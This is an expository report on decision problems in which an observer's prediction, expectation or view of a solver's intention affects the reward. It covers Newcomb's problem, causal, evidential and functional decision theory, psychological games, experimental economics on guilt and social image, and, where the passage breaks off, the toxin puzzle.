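# Self-referential decision problems with an observer to please

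## How an observer can make a decision refer to itself

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when the result depends partly on facts outside the agent's control. In most textbook problems, those facts concern weather, coins or markets, and the agent's deliberation doesn't change them. In a smaller class of problems, the result depends on how someone else sees the agent, such as what they expect the agent to do or what motive they see behind the act. In this report, the agent who must choose is called the solver, and the party whose view determines the reward is called the observer. The solver has to reason about an observer who is reasoning about the solver. Philosophers have debated such problems at least since Nozick published a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969).

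Parfit's hitchhiker is a simple case. A solver is dying in the desert, and a driver offers a lift to the city if the solver will withdraw $1,000 on arrival and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the promise but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, the solver already has the ride and gains nothing by paying. But a solver who foresees reasoning this way cannot honestly promise to pay, so the driver will almost certainly detect the lie and leave. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, value the solver's life at $1,000,000. If the driver is 99% accurate with both honest and dishonest solvers, those who would pay lose $10,990 on average, while those who would refuse lose $990,000.

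In general, the solver picks an act a, the observer forms a model m of the solver, and the solver receives a payoff u(a, m). The model can be anything from a detailed simulation to a one-word verdict. In the desert example, a is paying or refusing, and m is the driver's judgement of the promise. The act changes the payoff by $1,000, and the model changes it by $1 million.

### What the observer may respond to

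Problems of this form differ mainly in what m tracks:

- The visible act. A shopkeeper sees the customer pay and hands over the goods. An overseer, meaning an observer who scores an act after the solver has taken it, works the same way.
- A forecast of the act. A predictor fixes the reward before the choice, according to what it expects the choice to be.
- An intention. The toxin puzzle offers money for intending to drink a toxin, whether or not the drinking follows.
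- A motive. An observer might reward help that comes from kindness and withhold the reward when the same help is a bid for it.
- The reasoning. An observer might pay only solvers who reach their act by a certain route, such as the followers of one decision theory.
- The output of a simulation. The observer runs a copy of the solver and responds to what the copy does.

Real cases can fit more than one of these entries. The driver, for example, forecasts a payment by reading an intention. The distinctions matter when the solver can satisfy one kind of observer without satisfying another. A predictor who forecasts only the act will reward anyone who predictably performs it, whatever their reasons. But if a mind reader punishes everyone who follows a particular theory, no act will earn those people the reward. Yudkowsky and Soares use this difference to define fairness. They call a problem fair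 when the outcome depends only on the solver's behaviour in that problem, though they concede that the idea is hard to state exactly. For instance, a game that punishes anyone who acts as one particular agent would responds only to behaviour, yet that agent always loses.

When m is just the act as the observer sees it afterwards, there is no puzzle. The payoff becomes u(a, a), which depends only on the act, so the solver can compare acts one at a time, counting the observer's response among the consequences of each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who does not study because he thinks the effort is wasted whether he will pass or fail. His mistake is to treat passing as settled when studying makes it more likely. A worker who ignored the effect of effort on a bonus would make the same mistake.

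A decision refers to itself when the solver must take into account a model m that depends on the outcome of the solver's own deliberation by some route other than the act's effects. Let b(m) be the best act for a given m. A solver who treats m as fixed will choose b(m). An accurate forecaster will work out which act a this reasoning leads to and set m to match it. The solver's choice and the forecast are consistent only if the act is the best reply to a correct forecast of itself, that is, if a = b(a).

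Sometimes no act meets that condition. In Death in Damascus, which the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper adapted from an old story, a traveller learns that Death will come tomorrow to the city where it has forecast the traveller will be, and that its forecasts are perfect. The traveller can stay in Damascus or pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo. The better place to be is whichever city Death has not forecast, so any reason to expect to stay becomes a reason to flee, and vice versa. The philosopher James Joyce lets the traveller settle on believing that there is a 50.05% chance of staying, where both acts look equally good. That ends the oscillation, but the traveller still dies. Yudkowsky and Soares think the traveller should stop treating the forecast as fixed, accept that Death will come to whichever city the traveller chooses, and save the $1,000 by staying.

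### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem has the same elements without the oscillation, which is one reason it became the standard test. A solver faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing, or left it empty if it expected two-boxing. The solver knows all this except what the predictor expected.

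| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The case for taking both boxes is an argument from dominance:

1. The predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and nothing the solver does now will change that.
2. If the box is full, taking both boxes brings $1,001,000 and taking one brings $1,000,000.
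3. If the box is empty, taking both brings $1,000 and taking one brings nothing.
4. An act that does better in every possible state is the right act, so long as the states do not depend on the act.

The case for one box is an argument from expected value:

1. The predictor is right with probability R, whichever option the solver takes.
2. Nothing else the solver knows alters that figure, so the chance of a full box is R for a solver who takes one box and 1 − R for a solver who takes both.
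3. The value of an act is the average of its payoffs, weighted by their probabilities given that act.
4. The solver should take the act with the highest value.

One-boxing is then worth 1,000,000 × R. Two-boxing is worth 1,001,000 × (1 − R) + 1,000 × R, or 1,001,000 − 1,000,000 × R. One-boxing is worth more when 2,000,000 × R is more than 1,001,000, or R > 0.5005. At that threshold each option is worth $500,500. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, one box is worth $900,000 and two boxes $101,000. For other sums, the threshold is one half plus half the ratio of the small prize to the large one. If the small prize is a tenth of the large one, the threshold is still only 0.55.

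The two arguments conflict over the proviso in the last premise about dominance. The choice does not causally affect the contents of the box, but it is strong evidence about them, so the contents depend on it probabilistically. In *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, Schmidtz and Wright show that whether an option dominates depends on how one draws the table. If the columns read "predictor correct" and "predictor mistaken", neither option dominates, and taking one box appears to offer a 90% chance of a million. They decide which table to trust by asking whether the choice has a causal influence, and they illustrate this with an example from Nozick. Joe does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died of an inheritable disease that is genetically linked to an academic bent. Joe would prefer an academic career, and Nozick thought it would be wild for him to choose athletics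 to make it more likely that the healthy man is his father. Schmidtz and Wright would therefore take both boxes if they were sure that the choice had no causal influence on the contents, but only one if they could not rule that influence out.

### Three decision theories

The three leading theories all weight the payoffs u(a, m) by probabilities. They differ only in which probabilities they use, which depends on how they treat m when the solver compares acts.

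Under causal decision theory (CDT), one should choose the act with the best expected causal consequences. Where the act cannot affect m, the solver uses the same P(m) for every act, so two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more than one-boxing, however accurate the predictor is.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), one should choose the act with the highest expected value given that one takes it. The solver uses P(m | a), the probability of the model given the act, and takes one box whenever R is above 0.5005.

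Under functional decision theory (FDT), the solver chooses as if fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. The solver therefore asks what m would be if that procedure returned a. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the solver and the predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither causes the other's answer, but both must display 7336 for 6288 + 1048, so nobody working out what one shows would imagine the other showing something else. In the same way, a solver who imagines two-boxing should also imagine an empty box, so FDT recommends taking one box. FDT grew out of timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) proposed as an extension of causal models.

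EDT and FDT agree about Newcomb's problem but disagree about some other cases. In the smoking lesion problem, smoking is harmless, but a hidden lesion causes both a love of smoking and a deadly cancer. An EDT solver doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. An FDT solver smokes, because the lesion contains no representation of the solver's reasoning and so doesn't depend on what that reasoning concludes. The theories also disagree when the solver can already see what the observer has done, as in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, both full.

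| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | both boxes | one box | one box |
| Transparent boxes, both full | both boxes | both boxes | one box |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, once in the city | refuse | refuse | pay |
| Smoking lesion | smoke | refrain | smoke |

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, trace FDT's verdict on the transparent boxes to updatelessness. CDT and EDT solvers take their observations as given before comparing acts, while an FDT solver compares whole decision rules without taking its observations as given. Yudkowsky and Soares regard Parfit's hitchhiker as the same problem in another setting, where the rule "pay once safe" is the one that gets people out of the desert.

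An FDT solver has to reason about what would follow if a fixed procedure returned an answer that it does not in fact return, which is like asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 had a different sum. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that no satisfactory account of such reasoning exists and call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. A CDT solver, however, nearly always leaves with $1,000, while one-boxers leave with a million. Defenders of CDT usually answer that the problem rewards irrationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that they can also grant that a rational person would cultivate a disposition to one-box beforehand, and still hold that the act of one-boxing is irrational. That reply is consistent, but it implies that it can be a mistake to act on a disposition that was rational to acquire.

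The philosopher Ellery Eells, who defended EDT, argued that an EDT solver who knows their own beliefs and desires will take both boxes. In his view, the predictor based the prediction on those beliefs and desires, so the choice gives the solver no further evidence about what is in the opaque box. The argument works only if solvers know themselves very well, and it fails if the predictor understands how they choose better than they do.

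### What remains open about the problem

Recent work has focused on stating the problem precisely enough to see what the answers depend on. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, lists thirteen conditions. Most are uncontroversial. For example, the predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future, the solver has ample time to think after the boxes are filled, and only the money from this one episode matters. The demanding condition is that nothing the solver privately knows should change the probability that the prediction is correct, given the act. This is the second premise of the expected-value argument, and it is easy to break by accident. In a story Neal discusses, an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. She is, and she can tell from her classmates' jeers at one-boxers that such students nearly always take both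 boxes. She can therefore work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty. She learns nothing new from her choice, so EDT and CDT no longer disagree.

Randomising can also violate the condition. Suppose half of all solvers decide to take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor who can tell the groups apart, and who predicts the more likely act in each, is right 80% of the time. But a solver who has settled on 0.8 knows their group, and so knows that the box is full. Nozick blocked this by stipulating that the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who randomises. Neal finds this stipulation arbitrary and compares it to penalising solvers who use logarithms while thinking.

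Philosophers also disagree about how accurate the predictor must be. Nozick supposed that everyone would take both boxes if the accuracy were only 0.6. Neal doubts this and points out that many philosophers discuss the problem with 90% predictors. Neal's own answer depends on how the predictor works, which affects how accurate it can be. A predictor that uses statistical differences between groups of people could exist today and could be more accurate than 0.5005, and Neal would take both boxes against it. Neal argues that near-perfect accuracy would require simulating the solver's thoughts, and that even CDT would then favour one box, because the solver might be the simulation.

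Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, asks instead which theory a policy-maker should spread through a population. CDT does better if adopting it in place of EDT would raise the chance that the predictor expects two-boxing by less than the ratio of the small prize to the large one. With Newcomb's sums that ratio is 0.001, so EDT wins as soon as the predictor's forecasts respond even slightly to the theory people hold. Accuracy doesn't guarantee such a response, since a predictor who works only from age and schooling might be right well over half the time and still make the same forecasts if everyone changed theory tomorrow. Two-boxers can accept all of this, however, because their claim is about the individual act, not about which habit of choice earns more.

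*What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010) does not succeed in dissolving the dispute between one-boxers and two-boxers. It argues that the two sides are playing different games. One-boxers assume that the predictor controls how the prediction depends on the choice, while two-boxers assume that the solver can make the choice independent of the prediction. These assumptions are incompatible at almost any level of predictive accuracy, so on this view the paradox disappears once somebody specifies the game. Neal replies that the two-boxers' game leaves out the predictor's skill, which defines the problem. CDT solvers need only assume that their choice does not cause the prediction, and the two can still be correlated.

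In machine learning, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) also criticizes both older theories, claiming that CDT and EDT agents misrepresent the causal structure of problems such as Newcomb's problem. Philosophers remain split on that problem. In the 2020 survey reported in PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 39% of the 1,071 respondents on this question accepted or leaned towards taking two boxes and 31% towards taking one.

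### Watching, predicting and resembling

Another party may watch, predict, or merely resemble the solver. People often confuse these three relations.

When an observer watches the solver act, the act produces the observer's model of the solver, as with the shopkeeper, and under all three theories the solver should take that effect into account. A predictor instead bases its model on something earlier than the act, so the act is evidence about the model but doesn't cause it. A predictor may well watch the solver first; in Neal's version, it examines each solver in a separate room before it fills the boxes. But it can also predict people it has never seen, for example from their school records. The difficulty arises because the predictor anticipates where the solver's reasoning will end, which it can do without surveillance.

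A decision can also refer to itself without an observer, through resemblance between agents. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, a solver and a psychological duplicate sit in separate rooms and each choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000, and if both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the other receives nothing. The solver's payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the twin's act in place of the prediction. CDT solvers defect, while EDT and FDT solvers cooperate. Acausal reasoning means choosing based on what one's choice implies about agents one cannot causally affect. Proposals for acausal trade extend this reasoning to parties who will never meet.

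Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, use a "dependence function" to describe duplicates, predictors and anything else whose behaviour varies with the solver's. The function takes the solver's probability of choosing an act and returns the probability of the corresponding behaviour elsewhere. For an exact duplicate who cooperates whenever the solver does, the two probabilities are equal. For a predictor who is right 75% of the time, the probability of predicting one-boxing is 0.25 + 0.5p, where p is the solver's probability of taking one box. One-boxing then has an expected value of $750,000, and two-boxing $251,000.

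The function leaves out how the dependence arises, which affects what a solver can do about it. Someone who expects to meet Newcomb's predictor next week can resolve now to take one box, and if the resolution holds, the predictor will detect it. Because the resolution causes the prediction, a CDT solver would make it too. A similar resolution has no effect on a twin in a sealed room, and it may even make the solver less like the twin, so that the solver's choice reveals less about the twin's. The twin also pursues its own payoff and need not have any opinion of the solver, whereas the predictor matters to the solver only because of its opinion. Neal goes further and denies that the prisoner's dilemma supports one-boxing even by analogy. Given the usual assumptions about what the prisoners want, Neal agrees with CDT that they should not cooperate.

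## When the reward depends on what the observer expects

Newcomb's predictor either fills a box with money or leaves it empty, depending on its opinion of the solver. Economists have studied a more direct case, in which the opinion is itself part of the payoff. Ordinary game theory can't represent this case because it makes each player's payoff depend only on the players' acts. In 1989, John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced psychological games, in which payoffs also depend on the players' beliefs.

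Tipping is a standard example. *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2020) describes a traveller who takes a taxi in a foreign country and feels guilty about tipping less than the driver expects. If the traveller has M dollars and tips t, and the driver expects τ, the traveller's utility is M − t − θ × max(τ − t, 0), where θ is the weight of guilt relative to money. With θ = 2, each dollar withheld saves the traveller a dollar but adds as much guilt as losing two dollars would, so the traveller tips exactly what the driver expects. But the traveller can't see τ and has to guess it, so the tip depends on what the traveller believes the driver expects.

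Such beliefs form a hierarchy. A first-order belief assigns probabilities to what the other players will do, a second-order belief covers their acts and their first-order beliefs, and so on. In an ordinary game, a player's payoff is u(z), where z is the way the game ends. Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti replace this with u(z, μ), where μ is the player's whole hierarchy of beliefs before play begins, as Battigalli and Dufwenberg explain in *Dynamic psychological games* (2009). These beliefs are about the play itself, so a theory that predicts the players' acts must also predict their beliefs. Players in ordinary games can also be uncertain about each other's talents or tastes, but those are fixed before the game starts.

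A psychological Nash equilibrium does this by imposing two conditions:

1. Given the beliefs, no player would do better with a different strategy.
2. The beliefs are correct at every order. Everyone expects the strategies that the players actually follow, expects everyone else to expect them, and so on.

The taxi ride has many equilibria. If θ is above 1, the traveller will give any affordable tip that the driver expects, so any such expectation can be correct.

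Other games have no equilibrium in definite plans. In one of Battigalli and Dufwenberg's examples, player 1 can stay, which leaves player 2 with 5, or reach. If player 1 reaches, player 2 can take, which gives player 2 9 and player 1 1, or give, which reverses those payoffs. Player 2 wants to repay kindness and unkindness in kind. If player 1 reaches while expecting player 2 to take, reaching is generous, and player 2 wants to give. If player 1 expects player 2 to give, reaching is greedy, and player 2 wants to take. Player 2 therefore wants to abandon either plan when player 1 correctly anticipates it, which is the same problem the traveller had in Death in Damascus. If player 2 puts a weight of 1 on reciprocity in Battigalli and Dufwenberg's formula, player 1's expectation can be correct only if it is a 75% chance of taking, which makes taking and giving equally good for player 2.

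### A favour worth $90

In both of those games, the observer's expectation changes which act is best. In Newcomb's problem and in a smaller game, it changes only how much the solver gets. In the smaller game, an observer pays the solver $100 times q, where q is the probability the observer gave to the solver doing a certain favour. Doing the favour costs the solver $10.

| | Observer was sure of the favour (q = 1) | Observer was sure of a refusal (q = 0) |
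|---|---|---|
| Do the favour | $90 | −$10 |
| Refuse | $100 | $0 |

Refusing is worth $10 more at every value of q, so it is the dominant act. In equilibrium the solver refuses, the observer expects this, and the solver gets nothing. If the solver were unable to refuse and the observer knew this, the solver would get $90.

The same holds for solvers who do the favour only some of the time. If the solver does it with probability p and the observer knows p, the solver earns 100p − 10p = 90p on average. Raising p by one percentage point then earns the solver 90 cents if q rises with it, but costs 10 cents if q stays the same.

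This game doesn't strictly fit the 1989 framework, in which the only beliefs that can affect a player's payoff are the player's own. Battigalli and Dufwenberg's 2009 extension also allows the beliefs of others to affect it. The difference matters little here, because the solver can replace q with their own best estimate of it and get the same expected payoff.

### The hangman and the extra option

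Geanakoplos later applied psychological games to two philosophical puzzles, Newcomb's problem and the hangman's paradox. In the hangman's paradox, a judge tells a prisoner that the executioner will hang him at noon on a weekday next week and that the day will be a surprise. The prisoner reasons that it can't be Friday, because if he were still alive on Thursday afternoon, he would know. With Friday ruled out, a Thursday hanging would be no surprise either, and the same reasoning rules out every day back to Monday. He concludes that there can be no hanging. The executioner comes on Wednesday and surprises him.

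In *The Hangman's Paradox and Newcomb's Paradox as Psychological Games*, Geanakoplos (1996) asks when the executioner should come if he wants to surprise the prisoner as much as possible, whereas philosophers have mostly asked where the prisoner's reasoning goes wrong. He concludes that the executioner cannot surprise the prisoner at all, because the executioner cannot commit in advance to a random schedule.

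A two-day version shows how this can happen. Let the surprise be one minus the probability the prisoner assigned that morning to being hanged that day. A hanging on Tuesday then scores zero, because a prisoner who survives Monday is certain he will be hanged on Tuesday. Suppose first that the executioner draws the day by lot and has to keep to it. If the chance of Monday is h, the average surprise is h(1 − h), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 at h = 0.5. Over five weekdays, the best lottery gives an average of about 0.55.

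Suppose the executioner can change his mind after drawing lots for the day. If he draws Tuesday, he can do better by coming on Monday, as long as the prisoner is less than certain of a Monday hanging. The prisoner can work this out and becomes certain of Monday, so the executioner's freedom to change his mind reduces the surprise he wants to zero. In a longer week, the same reasoning, applied backward from Friday, again leads the prisoner to expect him on Monday.

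Geanakoplos explains Newcomb's problem the same way, with God as the predictor. A man who gains a dominant choice ends up worse off because God now expects something different of him. The problem can take the same form as the favour game. The solver receives $1,000,000 times the probability the predictor assigned to one-boxing, plus $1,000 for taking both boxes. If only the opaque box is available, the predictor is certain of one-boxing and the solver gets $1,000,000. Once the solver can also take both boxes, the equilibrium payoff drops to $1,000.

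In ordinary games, too, having an option can harm a player. Parfit's hitchhiker would be better off if he couldn't refuse to pay, because the driver would then offer him the lift. The harm there comes through the driver's action, whereas in Geanakoplos's analysis the expectation enters the payoff directly, so he needs psychological games rather than the standard Nash framework.

The game only partly accounts for the hangman's paradox. In the story, the prisoner is wrongly certain that he won't be hanged, so the hanging on Wednesday surprises him. The game can't reproduce this surprise because equilibrium beliefs are never wrong. Its prisoner is certain that he will be hanged on Monday, and he is right. The game also doesn't settle whether the prisoner can know that the judge's announcement is true.

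### What the equilibrium takes for granted

Geanakoplos's analysis gives two-boxers another answer to the complaint that they leave with so little. They can reply that the loss comes from having the second option, and that it falls on anyone whom the predictor expects to choose by dominance. A CDT solver who understood the favour game would pay up to $90 beforehand to give up the ability to refuse.

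But the analysis can't show that two-boxing is right, because the first equilibrium condition already compares acts as a two-boxer does, holding beliefs fixed. *Expectation vs. Reality* (2024) writes β(σ) for the beliefs that match a set of strategies σ. In a game with one active player, σ is an equilibrium if u(σ, β(σ)) is at least as high as u(σ′, β(σ)) for every alternative σ′. The beliefs still match σ when the player switches to σ′. *Bayesian Games with Intentions* (2016) likewise states explicitly that only beliefs in which σ is common belief matter when checking whether σ is an equilibrium.

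A one-boxer would compare u(σ, β(σ)) with u(σ′, β(σ′)), letting the beliefs change along with the strategy. In the favour game, the equilibrium test compares the $90 from doing the favour with the $100 from refusing an observer who still expects it. The one-boxer's test compares the same $90 with the $0 that solvers get when they refuse and the observer knew they would. The theory of psychological games includes no argument for choosing the first comparison over the second. Holding the observer's expectations fixed is sensible for taxi drivers, whose expectations stay the same when a passenger privately decides to tip less. One-boxers and two-boxers disagree about whether it is also sensible for an observer who would probably have foreseen the change of mind.

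The second condition is also weaker than it looks. It requires the observer to be right about what the solver does, but not to be able to tell solvers apart. An observer who had read the theory and gave every solver a zero chance of doing the favour would satisfy it without knowing anything about the individual. But the case for doing the favour depends on the observer giving different probabilities to different people. An EDT solver does the favour if the observer gives those who do it a probability more than 0.1 higher than those who refuse, since 0.1 × $100 covers the cost. Neal's objection that the two-boxers' game in Wolpert and Benford omits the predictor's skill applies here too.

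Guilt can change the solver's best choice without settling that dispute. Suppose refusing also lowers the solver's payoff by θ × q, because they feel guilty about denying a favour the observer expected. If θ is worth more than $10, doing the favour becomes the best reply to an observer who is sure of it, and $90 is an equilibrium payoff even under the two-boxer's comparison. A solver who dislikes letting people down can therefore do well without one-boxing on principle. Refusing an observer who expects a refusal also remains an equilibrium.

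### Paying to avoid an expectation

Several experiments have tested whether people care what an observer believes when the observer cannot reward or punish them. Most use the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money with an anonymous stranger who has no say. In *What you don't know won't hurt me*, Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) gave 40 students $10 each to divide in whole dollars. After the dictators had chosen, but before the receivers had heard about the game, the experimenters offered each dictator the option to take $9 and leave instead. The receiver would then get nothing and never learn there had been a game.

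A dictator who cares only about who gets the money should not take the exit, because a selfish dictator can keep $10 and a generous one can keep $9 and give away $1. Yet 11 of the 40 dictators took it, as did 9 of 21 in a second study. Across both studies, 20 of 61 dictators left, including 17 of the 43 who had first decided to give something.

Dictators may also have left to escape responsibility, to have fewer options, or because they assumed that the experimenters wanted them to use the exit. To test for these motives, Dana and colleagues ran a private version with 24 other dictators. The receiver would never hear of the game, and any gift would arrive with a note describing it as an additional payment for the day's work. The other motives for leaving should have been just as strong in this version, but only one dictator left. The samples are small, but the gap between 43% and 4% is too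 wide to be explained by chance.

Dana and colleagues suggest that a dictator's utility falls by *a* dollars for each dollar of difference between the gift and what the receiver expects. If the dictator thinks the receiver expects $5, keeping everything is worth 10 − 5*a*, giving $5 is worth 5, and leaving is worth 9. Dictators with *a* between 0.2 and 1 would keep all the money if they had to play, but would rather leave. Those with *a* above 1 would give $5, and they gain the most by leaving. The people who look most generous may therefore be the keenest to avoid the request. Similarly, Lazear, Malmendier and Weber found that when people could avoid a sharing game, subsidies for taking part attracted mainly the least generous sharers.

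The exit differs from Newcomb's problem because leaving causes the receiver to remain ignorant, so a CDT solver who cared about the receiver's opinion would leave too. The experiment shows that some people care what an observer believes, but it doesn't show how they would reason about a belief they could not affect.

### Looking fair

What players learn after the last move makes no difference in ordinary game theory, but it can make a large difference in psychological games, as in the private dictator game. Battigalli and Dufwenberg's review describes another example, from the economist Douglas Bernheim. People differ in how bright they like their clothes, but each wants others to think their taste is average. Everyone may wear the same moderate colour if tastes stay hidden, but they all wear what they like if their tastes will be revealed afterwards anyway.

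Andreoni and Bernheim (2009), in *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm*, apply this idea to the dictator game, where typically 20 to 30 percent of dictators give away exactly half. A taste for fairness doesn't easily explain this, because near an equal split, giving one more cent barely makes the split fairer but still costs the dictator a cent. Their model also includes a wish to be seen as fair. In the model, dictators who care about fairness to quite different degrees all give exactly half, and nobody gives slightly less, because that would make them look less fair-minded.

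An experiment tested the model by sometimes replacing the dictator's choice with a small fixed transfer. This happened at random with a known probability, and the recipient could not tell whether the dictator or chance had set the amount. A dictator could therefore give the small amount and hope the recipient would attribute it to chance. The model predicts that some dictators will give exactly that amount, that more will do so as the replacement becomes more likely, and that they will change their gifts to match if the experimenters change the fixed amount. Subjects behaved as predicted "to a striking degree".

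Kim and Kim (2019), in *Social image or social Norm?*, repeated the experiment and added a version in which the recipient always learned whether the dictator or chance had decided. Dictators in that version could no longer blame chance, but the possibility of an override still affected many dictators' choices. Kim and Kim infer that this possibility had changed the dictators' view of what was appropriate. Behaviour still differed significantly between the two versions, so the audience also mattered, but less than the original experiment had suggested.

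An audience evidently doesn't increase giving in every setting. *Giving in Dictator Games* (Koch and Normann, 2006) compared a standard anonymous game with one in which recipients did not know where the money came from, or even that they were in an experiment. Andreoni and Bernheim cite its published version as evidence that recipients' opinions have little effect when the recipient is remote enough from the dictator. In a pre-registered study, Rotella, Sparks and colleagues (2021) found that people gave no more when their decisions were public, or when there were pictures of eyes nearby, than when they decided in private. Participants did feel more observed when their decisions were public, so a failure to notice the audience probably doesn't explain the result.

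### Guilt about letting someone down

A person may also care about what the observer expects, apart from what the observer will think of them. Economists call this guilt aversion, and the tipping traveller has it. In Battigalli and Dufwenberg's example of a trust game, player 1 can keep 5 or trust player 2, who can then share, giving both players 10, or grab 14 and leave player 1 with nothing. A guilt-averse player 2 shares if 10 is more than 14 − θ × e, where θ is player 2's sensitivity to guilt and e is the payoff that player 1 expected. A sensible player 1 would give up 5 only if they expected at least 5 in return, so player 2 can infer from being trusted that e is at least 5. Any θ above 0.8 is then enough for sharing. A promise can work in a similar way, because if player 1 believes it, e goes up, and so does player 2's guilt from breaking it.

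The early evidence came from asking people what they thought the other player expected. In a 2006 trust experiment by Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg, players who cooperated believed, on average, that their partners had put the chance of cooperation at 54.2%, compared with 39.6% for players who did not. This fits guilt aversion, but it also fits a false consensus effect. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so those who already plan to cooperate may assume that others expect cooperation.

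Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues found a way to separate the two in *Testing Guilt Aversion*, a 2007 working paper that led to a journal article in 2010. They asked recipients to guess how generous people would be, then showed each guess to the person deciding how much to give. Recipients did not know that the deciders would see their guesses, so they had no reason to exaggerate, and the deciders knew this. If guilt depends on expectations, people who saw higher guesses should have given more.

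| Experiment | Pairs analysed | Correlation between guess and generosity |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | 84 | −0.075 |
| Trust game | 88 | 0.085 |
| Charness and Dufwenberg's trust game | 44 | −0.071 |

None of these correlations differs significantly from zero. In the repeat of Charness and Dufwenberg's game, the cooperators had seen slightly lower guesses than the others, 41.6% against 45.7%.

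One defense of guilt aversion, from Battigalli and Dufwenberg, is that reciprocity works in the opposite direction in trust games, because trust is less kind the more player 1 expects to gain from it. The two motives could therefore cancel out across a group of people. That can't explain the near-zero correlation in the dictator game, where the recipient has done nothing to reciprocate. Another defense is that people may feel no guilt about disappointing greedy expectations, but when Ellingsen and colleagues removed the guesses above half, the correlation was still only −0.008.

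The formula proposed by Dana and colleagues implies that gifts should rise with the amount the receiver expects, but Ellingsen and colleagues found no sign of this. Dictators who pay for a quiet exit may mind being thought selfish at all more than they mind giving less than the receiver expects. Ellingsen and colleagues suggest that pride and shame may have motivated the generosity they saw.

Later work has neither restored the case for a simple version of guilt aversion nor ruled one out. *A survey of belief-based guilt aversion in trust and dictator games* (Cartwright, 2019) concludes that the experimental evidence is consistent with guilt aversion, but that guilt aversion is hard to distinguish from an internalised norm, under which people do what they think is right whatever the other person expects. *Guilt and Fairness* (Stringhi, 2026) avoids relying on correlations with beliefs. Its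 experiment doubled the trustor's initial allocation and left the trustee's own payoffs unchanged, which could raise sharing if guilt mattered more or lower it if a dislike of inequality did. The rate of sharing fell from 44.1% to 20.3%, which favours the dislike of inequality. Beliefs about sharing fell by a similar amount, so expectations and behaviour moved together even though guilt was apparently not the main cause.

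## Rewards for an intention or a motive

The taxi driver and the observer in the favour game have expectations about what the solver will do. An observer can also reward a state of mind, whatever the solver does later. The best-known example comes from the philosopher Gregory Kavka, who had earlier written about nuclear deterrence. Someone who threatens to retaliate hopes never to have to, so the benefit comes from having the intention, and acting on it would only do harm.

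### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines an eccentric billionaire who shows the solver a vial of toxin that causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. The billionaire will pay $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, the solver intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will reliably detect whether the solver has this intention. The solver doesn't have to drink the toxin to get the money. Any payment will be in the bank by 10 a.m., and the solver is free to change their mind after that.

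The solver would happily be ill for a day to earn a million dollars. But by the afternoon the money will have arrived or not, and drinking will make no difference to it. Kavka points out that someone who plans to intend tonight to drink, and then to back out in the morning, doesn't intend to drink and at most intends to intend it.

The contract forbids the solver from hiring a hitman to enforce the drinking, pledging a fortune to a hated political party in case of failure, paying a hypnotist to implant the intention, or arranging to forget the relevant facts. A promise to oneself would help only people who take pride in never releasing themselves from such promises, and Kavka stipulates that the solver isn't one of them.

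Kavka also removes the evidence that divides people over Newcomb's problem by supposing that either nobody has had the offer before or past winners drank less often than past losers. An EDT solver therefore has no reason to treat drinking as a sign of having won. The solver can also check the bank balance by the afternoon, so the choice resembles Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes.

### Testing the argument

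The case against ever winning the money runs as follows:

1. Tomorrow afternoon, the solver will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to.
2. A rational solver will therefore not drink.
3. The solver can work this out before midnight.
4. Nobody can intend to do something while believing that they will have no reason to do it.
5. So a rational solver cannot intend to drink.

The third premise is secure because the contract forbids forgetting and hypnosis. The fourth depends on what an intention is. If it were a command to oneself, the solver could watch the clock and issue the command at midnight. Kavka thinks an intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for acting, so people can't intend whatever they like, just as they can't believe whatever they like. *Reasons to Intend* illustrates the point about belief with a job applicant who would be more likely to get an offer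 if they thought well of a certain president, but who can't adopt that opinion just for that reason.

Philosophers have had trouble stating the fourth premise so that it is true of everyone. Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, examines several versions. Under the strictest, people can form an intention only by considering reasons for the act itself. But someone torn between two options may settle on one just to clear their head for more important work, a benefit they get from deciding, whichever option they pick. A weaker version lets such benefits count, as long as the person also expects to have a good reason to act.

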